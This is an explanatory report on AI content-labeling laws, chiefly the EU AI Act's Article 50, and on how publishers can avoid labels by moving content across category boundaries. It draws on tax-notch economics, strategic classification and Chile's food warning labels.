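# How AI content-labeling rules get gamed through category boundaries

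## What AI labeling rules require and what counts as gaming them

AI labeling rules are laws that require companies and publishers to disclose that an artificial intelligence system made or altered content. The European Union, China, South Korea, India and some US states now have them. Depending on the law, the disclosure is a notice that people can see or hear, a signal that only software can read, or both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's rules, say the rules aim to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, fraud and manipulation at scale.

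Every such law needs a category boundary, a line between content that must carry a label and content that need not. Anyone who expects to lose readers or sales because of a label has a reason to keep their content just outside that line. That expectation has some support. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a POLITICO article in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites evidence that audiences engage markedly less with media when they learn that AI made it.

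A newspaper's website might carry a reporter's article on a town council decision with a short AI-written summary, an example close to one the European Commission uses. Because the summary informs the public on a matter of public interest, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the newspaper to label it as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The summary can therefore run without a label if the editor-in-chief has checked it. The labeling duty does not apply when a reader asks a chatbot to summarize the same news, because the Commission does not count a text as published when only the user who prompted it can see it.

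Whether the same text needs a label depends on two things the newspaper controls: what an editor did beforehand and how many people can open the page.

### Marks and labels

In addition to the newspaper's label, the EU scheme requires the company whose AI system wrote the summary to mark the text, whether or not an editor looks at it. A mark is a machine-readable signal, attached to the content or embedded in it, that most readers will never notice. The European Commission takes "machine-readable" to mean that software can easily identify, recognize and extract the signal without human help.

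A watermark is a mark inside the content itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method the company chose for its Claude models. A language model writes one word at a time, picking each from a list of candidates, and often several would work equally well. After "the weather today was cold and", for example, both "overcast" and "grey" are fine. Normally the model uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark on, the randomness comes from a secret key combined with the previous few words. The text still reads normally, but someone with the key can compare its words with the choices the key would have produced and estimate the probability that Claude was involved.

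Because of this design, the evidence builds up with length and is weak wherever the model had little choice. The watermark has nothing to act on in a factual sentence with one right ending, or in a human essay in which Claude corrected four commas. The technique is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

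When Claude produces an image file, Anthropic attaches provenance metadata, a small, cryptographically signed note recording that the file was made or processed with Claude. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use, and any compatible tool can read it. Because the note doesn't change the picture itself, it is easy to lose. Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that a screenshot or a change of file format can strip it. A text watermark, by contrast, stays with the words when someone copies and pastes them.

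The AI Act's recitals also mention logging, in which a provider records what its system produced, and fingerprinting, in which it stores a compact signature of each output to compare with copies found later. A provider may use one technique or several, but the Act requires the whole solution to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible. According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), no single technique yet meets all four requirements, so the EU's code of practice encourages providers to layer several.

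The European Commission reads Article 50 as requiring both marking and a means of detection that is available to people who may come across the content and gives them a result they can understand. Practice is still some way behind this. Anthropic offers a free public checker for its file metadata, but its text watermark detector is in private preview, open to regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and certain other organizations. Our newspaper could probably get access, but most of its readers could not.

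A label, by contrast, is meant for people, and the European Commission says they must be able to perceive it without special tools or any particular action, so a line in the terms of use or a notice under several menus does not count. Publishers can design their own label or use a ready-made one. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice* describes three free icons: one for deepfakes, one for content generated entirely by AI, and one for content altered in part by AI.

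### What Article 50 requires, and since when

Article 50 contains four main duties. Two concern AI systems themselves. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine (Article 50(1)), and deployers must tell people when they are using emotion recognition or biometric categorization on them (Article 50(3)). The other two duties cover content.

| Provision | Who owes it | What they owe | Applies from |
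|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(2) | Provider | A mark on AI-made or AI-altered audio, images, video and text, and a way to detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 50(4), deepfakes | Deployer | A label on images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(4), text | Deployer | A label on published AI text about matters of public interest, with an exemption for reviewed text | 2 August 2026 |
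| Article 50(5) | Both | Clear, distinguishable and accessible information, no later than the first exposure | With the duty it supports |

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the town council case, the AI company is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer. The journalist who pressed the button is neither, because the European Commission does not treat employees who act under instructions as separate deployers. A firm that builds an image generator in-house and makes deepfakes with it can be both provider and deployer. Social networks that only host other people's content are not providers or deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does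 not require it.

The marking duty has exceptions of its own, among them one for systems that only assist with standard editing.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted the end of this grace period on the day it expired. Deployers had no grace period and have had to label content since 2 August 2026.

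For content made before the labeling rules took effect on 2 August 2026, the European Commission goes by the date of generation for deepfakes and the date of publication for text. A deepfake generated before that day never needs a label. An article that an AI system wrote in July needs one if the newspaper first published it in September.

The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is whichever is lower, and Jarovsky adds that the same applies to "small mid-caps", the next size up, for the marking duty. A group with €2 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a local paper with €4 million up to €120,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, but the Commission's AI Office takes over where the same company provides both the general-purpose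 model and the system built on it. Anyone who believes that someone has broken the rules can lodge a complaint.

### The standing of the Guidelines and the Code

Two further documents fill in what Article 50 leaves open, and neither is law.

The Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the article and give examples of what falls inside and outside each duty. On 20 July 2026 the European Commission (2026) approved the content but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready. The Guidelines appear to have been formally adopted since then. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages, and Jarovsky links to them in the EU's Official Journal, under the number C/2026/6005.

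The European Commission's published interpretation of the Act is not binding. As the Commission points out, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A publisher who tries to stay just outside a labeling requirement by following one of the Commission's examples exactly can still lose in court, and so can a regulator who relies on the Commission's stricter readings. Garina, working from the draft text in June, expected the distinction between deepfakes and ordinary editing to be decided case by case until enforcement practice develops.

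The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is a voluntary set of practical commitments for companies. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. On 8 July the Commission issued an opinion that the code adequately covers Article 50(2), (4) and (5), and the AI Board, where the member states sit, endorsed that view a day later, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The code has one section for providers and another for deployers. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 must have signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider section. The deployer signatories are more varied and include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, many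 advertising agencies, and news publishers such as Delfi and 15min.

Signing the Code mostly gives a company an easier relationship with regulators. The European Commission says the authorities will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply, should compare their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. A signatory that opts out of a section loses the advantage for that section. Authorities may also count commitments kept under the Code as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. But Garina stresses that adherence does not guarantee compliance, because the authorities still decide whether a company has met Article 50.

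### Rules outside the EU

China acted earlier and gave duties to more parties. Four government agencies released its labeling Measures in March 2025, effective 1 September that year, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025). The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), distinguishes "explicit" labels, which users can plainly perceive, from "implicit" ones, which are stored in the file's data and not easily noticed. The EU calls these labels and marks, respectively. Both duties fall first on the companies that offer generation services. Huanqiu's *人工智能生成合成内容标识、传播、审核等如何发展?* lists where the visible label goes in each medium (for video, on the opening frame and around the player) and what the metadata must contain, including the provider's name or code and a number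 for the item. According to Linklaters' *China dual-track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development*, app stores must ask whether an app offers AI generation and review its labeling materials, and people who post AI content must declare it.

The Chinese Measures also let providers supply content without a visible label when a user asks for it. Under Article 9, in the copy that Zhejiang A&F University hosts, the user agreement must make the user responsible for labeling, and the provider must keep logs for at least six months. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

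The other laws differ mainly in whom they bind. The dates here are those in each law as enacted. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to notify users and label the output. India's amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, put the duty on online intermediaries, and large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic and then check the answer. California's SB 942 applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start to 2 August 2026 and added later duties for large platforms and camera makers. New York's law, which starts in June 2026, is the narrowest. It requires whoever produces an advertisement to disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. Both state laws may face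 federal challenges, because President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to contest state AI laws in court. The order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

### Four responses to a labeling duty

Suppose the newspaper's managers do not want an AI label above their council coverage. They have four options, and people tend to call at least three of them "gaming".

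Those covered by a labeling rule can comply by accepting the label. One documented case among providers is Anthropic, which cites the AI Act as its reason for watermarking Claude's text. It applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to confine it to one region.

A newspaper can have a reporter write the summary instead of using AI, which removes the need for a label. This is a real change, because the item crosses the category boundary and the quality the label is meant to disclose changes too. Some legislators would be pleased with this outcome, and the only apparent loser is the newspaper, which now pays for the reporter's time.

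Or the newspaper can replace the summary with a "summarize this" button that has a chatbot write much the same text anew for each reader who presses it. The European Commission places a chatbot's news summary outside the text-labeling duty if only the user who prompted it can see it. Readers would still get unreviewed AI prose about the same council decision, but the newspaper would not have to label it under Article 50(4). This is relabeling, because the item has moved outside the category that requires a label while the facts the label should disclose have not changed.

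The button is a hypothetical case based on the Commission's example, and it might not avoid the labeling duty. The Commission also says that a text can count as published when many unrelated people can access it one after another, which is roughly what happens when thousands of readers call up near-identical summaries. The separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system could also apply. The labeling duties are four months old and the grace period for marks has only just ended, so most claims about relabeling under Article 50 are still predictions.

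The last option, leaving the AI summary up with no review and no label, is a plain violation. The European Commission describes a closely similar case, a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without any deliberate human review, and says it does not qualify for the exemption.

Of the four, only relabeling exposes a flaw in the wording of the rule. When the newspaper complies or hires a reporter, readers end up correctly informed. When it breaks the rule, the wording already covers the summary, but nobody catches the newspaper and the fine is too small to matter. Better detection tools and more inspectors would help with that, but not with the button, because if the button takes the summary outside the rule, there is no breach to detect. A higher fine could even make relabeling more common, since it gives the newspaper more reason to avoid being covered by the rule. To stop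 relabeling, either the rule has to be reworded or a court has to interpret the existing wording differently.

Sorting real cases into these four boxes is harder than the newspaper example suggests, for two reasons.

Whether dropping a label counts as gaming the rule depends on what the label is for. Suppose the editor-in-chief carefully checks the AI summary against the article and the council's minutes, finds nothing wrong, and runs it unlabeled. If the label exists to report that a machine wrote the text, nothing relevant has changed, and the law itself has authorized a relabeling. If it exists to warn readers about machine-written text that nobody has vouched for, the editor's check is a real change. The second reading fits Article 50(4) better, since the exemption would make little sense otherwise. But readers learn from the label only that AI was involved, and those who take it at face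 value will assume that people wrote the unlabeled summaries.

Whether a practice games the rule or violates it also depends on who interprets the rule. An editor who clicks "approve" without reading has arguably put the text through "a process of human review" under the Act's wording. The European Commission says that cursory approval does not qualify, so publishing the text without a label would be a violation. The Commission's view does not bind the courts, so a newspaper that works this way cannot yet know whether it has found a gap in the rule or is breaking it.

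## Why firms move products across a category line

A firm benefits from moving a product out of the labeled category when the move costs less than keeping the label would. A small model makes this comparison exact.

In a simple model, each item has a score x from 0 to 100. For newspaper articles, x could be the percentage of words that an AI system wrote. Article 50 contains no such score, but using one simplifies the arithmetic. The rule requires a label on every item that scores above a threshold t. The label costs the item's owner L, mostly in lost readers or sales, and lowering the score costs c per point.

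To escape the label, the owner of an item with score x has to lower the score to the threshold t, which costs c per point, or c(x − t) in total. This is worthwhile if the total is less than L, the loss from being labeled. Owners therefore lower the score of every item less than L/c points above the threshold and accept the label on items with higher scores.

Suppose the threshold is 50, the label costs €100 and lowering an article's score by one point costs €4. Then L/c is 25. An article that scores 60 needs €40 of rewriting to avoid the label, so its publisher rewrites it. An article that scores 80 would need €120 of rewriting, so its publisher accepts the label. If each point costs only €0.50, L/c is 200, which is more than the whole scale. A publisher can then get even a fully machine-written article down to 50 for €25, so no article carries a label.

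The table assumes 100 articles at even intervals along the scale, so that 50 of them start above the line.

| Cost of the label (L) | Cost per point (c) | L/c | Articles that cross | Articles still labeled | Total spent on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | €1,250 |
| €40 | €4 | 10 | 10 | 40 | €200 |
| €100 | €0.50 | 200 | 50 | 0 | €625 |
| €10 | €0.50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | €100 |

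Who crosses depends only on the ratio of L to c. Total spending is a poor measure of the damage, because publishers in the third row spend half as much as in the first, yet the label disappears completely.

### Notches and bunching

The threshold is a notch, a point where a tiny change in a product causes a jump in its legal treatment. Tax law has many notches, and tax economists have studied them most closely. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives the example of a US credit for retirement savings. A married couple with an income of $30,000 got back 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits. At $30,001 the rate fell to 20%, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600.

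If people respond to a notch as the model predicts, items pile up just on the favorable side, which economists call bunching, and leave a gap on the other side. In the first row of the table, 25 articles move to exactly 50, and none remain between 50 and 75. Researchers have looked for bunching in Chilean packaged food, among other places.

In practice, these holes are rarely empty. Slemrod describes work by Kleven and Waseem on notches in Pakistan's income tax, where many wage earners stayed just above the line even though earning slightly less would have given them more leisure and more money after tax. The self-employed responded more, which Kleven and Waseem attribute to frictions such as wage earners having to change jobs to change their hours. A publisher that has not read the rule, or can't quickly change how its newsroom works, will also stay put. For the first months of a new law,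 L/c is probably closer to a ceiling on crossing than to a forecast of it.

Most of the lines in Article 50 depend on what kind of thing an item is, rather than on an amount, as the savings credit does. Slemrod calls lines like these characteristic notches and sorts them by who, what, when, where and why. The AI Act's labeling rules include at least three of these kinds: the exception for personal use (who), the test of whether an image would falsely appear authentic (what) and the start date of 2 August 2026 (when).

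Lines based on characteristics tend to be unclear at first. US tax law uses a twenty-factor test to tell employees from independent contractors, and many of the factors are hard to measure. Over time, regulations and rulings settle which combinations fall on each side, and once that is clear, Slemrod writes, "bunching will follow". The Commission's worked examples could have the same effect on Article 50, since honest publishers can use them to learn what to label, and reluctant ones can use them to stay just outside the labeling requirement.

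### When the score is only a proxy

When a firm moves a product across a category line, any loss to the public depends on what the rule measures. If a rule puts a warning on sugary drinks and a manufacturer takes out the sugar, both the drink's score and the sugar people care about go down. This real change in the product is arguably a better result than the warning.

Often, though, x is a proxy, a measurable feature that the rule uses in place of what matters. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with many books at home do well at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its students, but once parents learned of this, they could fill their attics with books nobody reads. That would raise their children's scores without making the children any better prepared.

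Whether a lower AI score indicates a better article can depend on how the owner lowered it. A reporter who checks an AI draft against the council's minutes and rewrites half of it has lowered the AI share and improved the article. A publisher who runs the draft through a paraphrasing tool may lower only the share that a detector reports.

Taxes on proxies produce some of the largest recorded responses. The US taxes capital gains when the owner sells the asset, although the sale date says little about when the owner earned or will spend the money. Owners sold an extraordinary amount at the end of 1986, just before the top rate rose from 20% to 28%. Slemrod has proposed that people change the timing of a transaction most readily, then how they arrange or report it, and only then how much they work or save. He thinks much of the evidence fits this ranking, though nobody has fully explained it.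 If it also holds for AI labels, publishers who can choose will usually relabel before they make real changes.

### Where to draw the line

Legislators who expect people to cross a line can still choose where to draw it. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) treats each product as a bundle of characteristics, such as a car's carrying capacity and style. The government draws a line through one characteristic and taxes everything above it at a higher rate. Buyers who wanted only a little of that characteristic are unaffected, while those who wanted a great deal pay the higher tax. Those in between switch from the product they would have preferred to one exactly at the line.

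Some of the products firms switch to did not exist before the tax. The paper calls this tax-driven product innovation. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers came up with a three-wheeled "motorcycle" with benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more than panel trucks, and soon had panel trucks with glass windows and upholstered back seats. When the US put an excise tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or more, manufacturers made them 17.9 inches long. Products just above the line also disappear, because nobody will pay the tax for so little extra.

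The "summarize this" button would be an innovation of this kind if a newspaper introduced it only to avoid the label.

Gillitzer and colleagues prove that a government able to set a separate tax for every possible product would never choose a notch, because replacing the jump in tax with a slope would leave both buyers and the treasury better off. But with only two rates, a notch is generally part of the best available policy. Other things equal, the line should go where few people would cross it, perhaps at a combination of characteristics that hardly anyone wants.

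Their reasoning needs some adjustment for labels, which raise no revenue, so the legislator has to count uninformed readers instead of lost tax. The argument for slopes carries over in part. An ordinary AI label is what Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, call a sharp line, where a small change in circumstances leads to a significant change in treatment. Suppose a newspaper had to state an article's AI share instead, and lost €2 for each percentage point above 50. An article written entirely by AI would still cost it €100. If rewriting cost €4 per point, no newspaper would do it, because each point would cost twice what it saved. If rewriting cost €0.50 per point, every newspaper would still go all the way down to 50. A sliding scale removes the extra incentive near the line, but it doesn't prevent gaming when the AI share is nearly free to change.

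Weisbach (1999), writing as a lawyer in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, criticizes courts and tax authorities for drawing lines by asking what a word such as "corporation" or "debt" essentially means. He thinks they should ask how people will change what they do depending on where the line is drawn.

His main example is the old US test for whether a business was a corporation, whose profits were taxed twice, or a partnership, whose profits were taxed once. The test counted four features that supposedly belonged to corporations, such as centralized management and unlimited life. Lawyers found ways to avoid them. For example, a business did not have unlimited life if the death or bankruptcy of a member would dissolve it, so the founders wrote that into the agreement and then agreed among themselves to carry on regardless. The business ran as before and the Treasury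 collected no extra tax, but the business had to pay lawyers and accountants. The Treasury eventually dropped the four features and, roughly speaking, taxed a business as a corporation if its shares were publicly traded, which a company that needs the stock market can't easily avoid.

Weisbach generalizes from this with three transactions, A, B and C, where the law treats A and C differently and has to group B with one of them. He argues that B should go with whichever it can more easily replace. *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (Weisbach 2000) uses a formal model to reach the same conclusion, that an item should be taxed like its closest substitutes, often even if that means extending an inefficient tax. According to the earlier article, however, if people can easily switch from B to some further alternative, a heavy tax on B mostly drives them there.

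A newspaper publisher who wants AI text without a label can replace labeled, unreviewed AI articles with the button in an afternoon, but replacing either with a reporter's articles means hiring someone. By Weisbach's argument, the button therefore belongs in the same category as the labeled articles, whatever "published" may mean in the abstract. If the newspaper could then move the same text to, say, an unlabeled audio bulletin, that category would have to include the bulletin too.

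Firms can exploit even a well-placed line. Weisbach himself notes signs that the new US rule cost more revenue than the Treasury expected, partly because multinationals set up entities that were corporations under foreign law but partnerships under US law.

### Setting a threshold that people will react to

Hardt and colleagues model the legislator's problem as a two-player game. Jury publishes a rule that accepts some inputs and rejects others. Contestant sees the rule and may change the input at a cost. Jury wants to classify the *original* input correctly. Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. As in the crossing model, with 2 in place of L, Contestant changes a rejected input whenever it can get acceptance at a cost below 2.

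The game assumes that both players know the costs, that Contestant always makes the best available move, and that the rule is public. The last assumption fits legislation, which has to be published. According to the paper, secrecy probably wouldn't work for long anyway, since outsiders can often infer a rule from its results.

The main theorem covers costs that depend only on the difference between an item's starting and final positions on a single scale, as in the crossing model. For these costs, a threshold shifted to allow for how far people will move their items works as well as any more complicated rule. An algorithm can find a nearly optimal threshold from a reasonable number of examples. Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the assumed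 costs were partly wrong.

Suppose the regulator in the worked example wants to label exactly the articles that start above 50. With L at €100 and c at €4, publishers will lower an article's score by up to 25 points to avoid the label, so the regulator should set the threshold at 25 to get this result. The publisher of an article that starts at 45 will spend €80 to bring it down to 25 and run it without a label. Bringing down an article that starts at 55 would cost €120, so it keeps the label.

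Publishers still spend about €1,250 in total, but the money now comes from those whose articles started between 25 and 50 and never deserved a label. The method also relies on all publishers facing similar costs. A small paper that pays €20 per point would accept the label on an article at 45 rather than spend €400 to bring it down to 25, while a content farm that pays €0.50 per point could bring a fully automated article down to 25 for €37.50.

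When c is €0.50 for everyone, no threshold works. The shifted threshold would be −150 (50 minus 200), far below the bottom of the scale. Even if the regulator demanded a score of zero, a fully automated article could reach it for €50 and save €100. Hardt and colleagues show the same thing geometrically for rules that combine several features. If people can change a feature for free, the best rule may as well give it no weight. The regulator has to find another feature that costs more to fake.

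The problem becomes much harder when costs are more complicated. The paper proves that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. Legislators don't use algorithms to find optimal rules, so these results apply only loosely to their work. Still, when products have many features and firms can change them in many ways, nobody should expect to get the line right at the first attempt.

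Jury's goal is also odd for some labels. Because only the original input counts, a manufacturer who really removes the sugar gets no credit in the model. The model fits best where x is a proxy.

### How far this carries over to AI content

The food and car manufacturers in these examples had to change a physical product. A publisher may only have to edit a file or reword the description of how it was made, which can cost almost nothing. When the cost is that low, the third row of the table applies and the category empties.

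AI content also offers many routes to nearly the same work, and the owner will take the cheapest. Suppose rewriting still costs €4 per point, but for a flat €30 a publisher can turn any article into output from the summary button. The publisher will rewrite articles up to 7.5 points above the line and use the button for the rest, so none will carry a label. Making rewriting more expensive would not get any more articles labeled. The algorithm from Hardt and colleagues can handle several routes at once, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of routes.

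Some routes to an exemption are expensive. Careful human review takes someone's time for every article, so a site that posts a thousand AI articles a day would have to pay for a thousand reviews a day. Whether that expense deters the site depends on how much review the exemption requires.

L, the other half of the ratio, is less certain. Platforms may add little to it. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), YouTube says that disclosing AI use does not limit a video's reach or its eligibility to earn money, and Spotify says that it does not rank music lower for responsible disclosure. The rest of L depends on the audience, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a label puts people off. If L is close to zero, few owners will cross unless c is also close to zero, though any positive L is enough when c is exactly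 zero.

Companies that make AI systems have different incentives from publishers. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) describes these companies' incentives as conflicting. One risk it lists is model collapse, in which AI models get worse because they train on AI output, so a company that trains on web data has its own reasons to want that output marked. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) predicts that powerful AI companies will resist labels on individual pieces of content more than they resist publishing totals, such as how much of a platform's material is synthetic. Under the crossing model, this may be because a total attaches no L to any particular item, so an owner gains little by moving one across the line.

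### A model of mandatory disclosure

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) uses an economic model to compare two AI disclosure policies for a platform such as YouTube. Under one, the platform alone looks for AI content and labels what it finds. Under the other, creators must label their own AI content, and the platform penalizes those it catches hiding it.

In Wu and colleagues' model, AI makes content cheaper to produce, and creators differ in how much they gain from using it. Viewers value content less when it carries an AI label, and less still when the platform exposes a creator who hid their use of AI. Detection in the model is imperfect, consistent with studies they cite in which leading detectors often fall below 80% accuracy.

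They find that mandatory disclosure is the better policy only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap. If the content is poor, the rule mainly discourages AI use and improves nothing. If it is very good, the viewers' discount and the cost of enforcement hold back worthwhile content. As AI improves, the platform's best policy shifts from strict deterrence to partial screening and then to no enforcement. Creators as a group lose from mandatory disclosure even where the platform gains.

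"Better" here means more profitable for the platform. A parliament that wants to prevent deception could reasonably keep a labeling duty long after a platform would have dropped it. The creators also choose only whether to use AI and whether to admit it. They can't redesign the content so that the duty no longer applies, though that choice matters most for relabeling.

A fine for hiding AI use can lead publishers to move more articles across the category line. In the earlier example, a label costs €100 and rewriting costs €4 per point. If publishers who hide AI use have a 60% chance of getting caught, and the only consequence is having to bear the label, hiding costs €60 on average. Publishers then rewrite the 15 articles nearest the line and hide AI use in the other 35. Adding a €100 fine raises the average cost of hiding to €120, more than the label itself, so nobody hides. Twenty-five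 articles now carry honest labels, which is a large improvement. But the number that cross the line also rises from 15 to 25, and inspectors can't fine publishers for the ten extra articles because those articles no longer need a label.

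## Numerical thresholds and how they are measured

A numerical threshold consists of a number and a way of measuring whatever the number limits, and firms can respond to either. When Chile put warning labels on sugary food, firms usually got under the limit by removing sugar. Two American rules, one on trans fat and one on hemp, gave firms some control over the unit of measurement, which was a cheaper way to get under the limit.

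### Chile's warning labels

Since June 2016, Chile has required packaged food to carry a warning on the front for each of four limits it exceeds, so a cereal can be labeled both "high in sugar" and "high in calories." The limits apply per 100 grams of a solid or 100 milliliters of a liquid, and Chile later tightened most of them in two further stages.

| Limit | Solids, 2016 | Solids, 2018 | Solids, 2019 | Liquids, 2016 | Liquids, 2018 | Liquids, 2019 |
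|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (kcal) | 350 | 300 | 275 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Sugar (g) | 22.5 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Sodium (mg) | 800 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Saturated fat (g) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Legislators announced all three stages at the start. Foods with no added sugar, sodium, saturated fat, honey or syrup are exempt, so plain oats have no calorie warning.

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, measured the labels' effect with data on every purchase at Walmart's Chilean stores from May 2015 to March 2018. They followed about 524,000 regular customers and matched the products to nutrition tables from 2016, 2018 and 2021. After the labels arrived, these customers bought 24.9 grams of sugar per dollar spent, down about 9% from 27.3, and 457 kilocalories, down about 6% from 488. Part of the drop remains when the calculation holds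 every recipe at its 2016 values, so shoppers must have switched products. The rest comes from firms changing their recipes.

This is a before-and-after comparison because the law applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected shoppers to compare with. Sugar per dollar would also fall if food became more expensive, but the results look similar when measured per kilogram and liter.

The recipes show clear bunching. In 2016, the sugar content of juices and cereals was not concentrated near the future limits, and more than half of the juices were above the first one. By 2018, most juices had moved below it. In the 2021 data, the bunching among liquids had moved to the stricter limit of 5 grams. Bunching alone doesn't prove that anyone reacted to a rule, though. Many milk products were already at 5 grams before the law because whole milk naturally contains about that much sugar.

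In an earlier study of breakfast cereal alone, *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) counted the products that moved from above a limit to below it. Of 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were below it two years later, eight of them right at 350. Of 27 above the sugar limit, nine had dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Weighted by earlier sales, the average cereal lost 11.5% of its sugar and 2.8% of its calories.

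Most of this fits the crossing model. Cereals that started close to a limit were the most likely to move. The cost of the label, L, depended on whether shoppers learned anything new from it. Sales of labeled cereals fell by about 26% relative to unlabeled ones. Sales of cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in calories fell by around 40% and did not recover, while the drop for cereals whose reputation already matched the label faded after six months.

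The cost of crossing, c, varied by food. Nearly all the yogurts that had been above the sugar limit dropped below it, but fewer than 10% of the cookies did. A cheap sweetener can replace the sugar in yogurt, but in a cookie, sugar also provides bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble.

### Why the bunching did some good

Manufacturers whose products bunched just under the Chilean limit had mostly made real changes to them. Cereals that bunched under the sugar limit lost an average of 8.2 grams of sugar per 100 grams. The law sets its limits per 100 grams, so a smaller box or suggested serving would not have helped a cereal meet them, and Barahona and colleagues found no sign that cereal makers changed their package sizes. An inspector can also check the sugar content by testing the cereal, without asking how the factory made it.

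Firms could have cut one nutrient and raised another that was still under its limit. Barahona and colleagues report little evidence of this in their supermarket-wide study. But their appendix shows that solid foods reformulated to reduce sugar gained an average of about 206 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams, which fits badly with that conclusion.

The cereal study estimates the labels' value using a model in which shoppers choose by price, taste and how healthy they believe a cereal to be, while the harm depends on what it actually contains. If firms do nothing, labels are worth $0.27 a year to the average shopper, or 1.1% of spending on cereal. This falls to $0.25 when firms can adjust their prices, but rises to $0.46, or 1.8% of cereal spending, when they can also change recipes, even though the reformulated cereals cost more to make. The firms' efforts to avoid the label therefore made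 the policy about 70% more valuable than if they had ignored it.

The gain is small, about 8% of what perfectly informed shoppers would get. It also depends on strong assumptions. The model holds taste constant when a recipe changes, and the data on beliefs come from 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time. Shoppers also lost some information when cereals were reformulated to fall below the limit. A cereal with 22 grams of sugar now looked the same from the front as one with 5, and the unlabeled group became sweeter on average than it would have been without the reformulated cereals. In the model, this effect outweighs the benefit of the lower-sugar recipes, and the overall gain from healthier cereal comes from calories.

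Barahona and colleagues used a simpler version of the model, in which shoppers misjudge only sugar, to find the best sugar limit for cereal. A regulator who expected no reaction from firms would choose 16.5 grams per 100 grams, where the label tells shoppers the most. A regulator who expected firms to react would choose 8.5 grams, and shoppers would gain 20% more. Chile's final limit for solids, 10 grams, is close to that. Hardt and colleagues also recommend a stricter line when people will react to it, but they want to offset the reaction, whereas a food regulator wants firms to react more.

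Under Chile's single limit for all solid foods, categories that account for 59% of spending had almost all of their products labeled or almost none, so the label could not help shoppers choose within them. Legislators considered and rejected separate limits for each category, partly because shoppers might find them confusing. Separate limits would also have required someone to decide which category each product belonged to.

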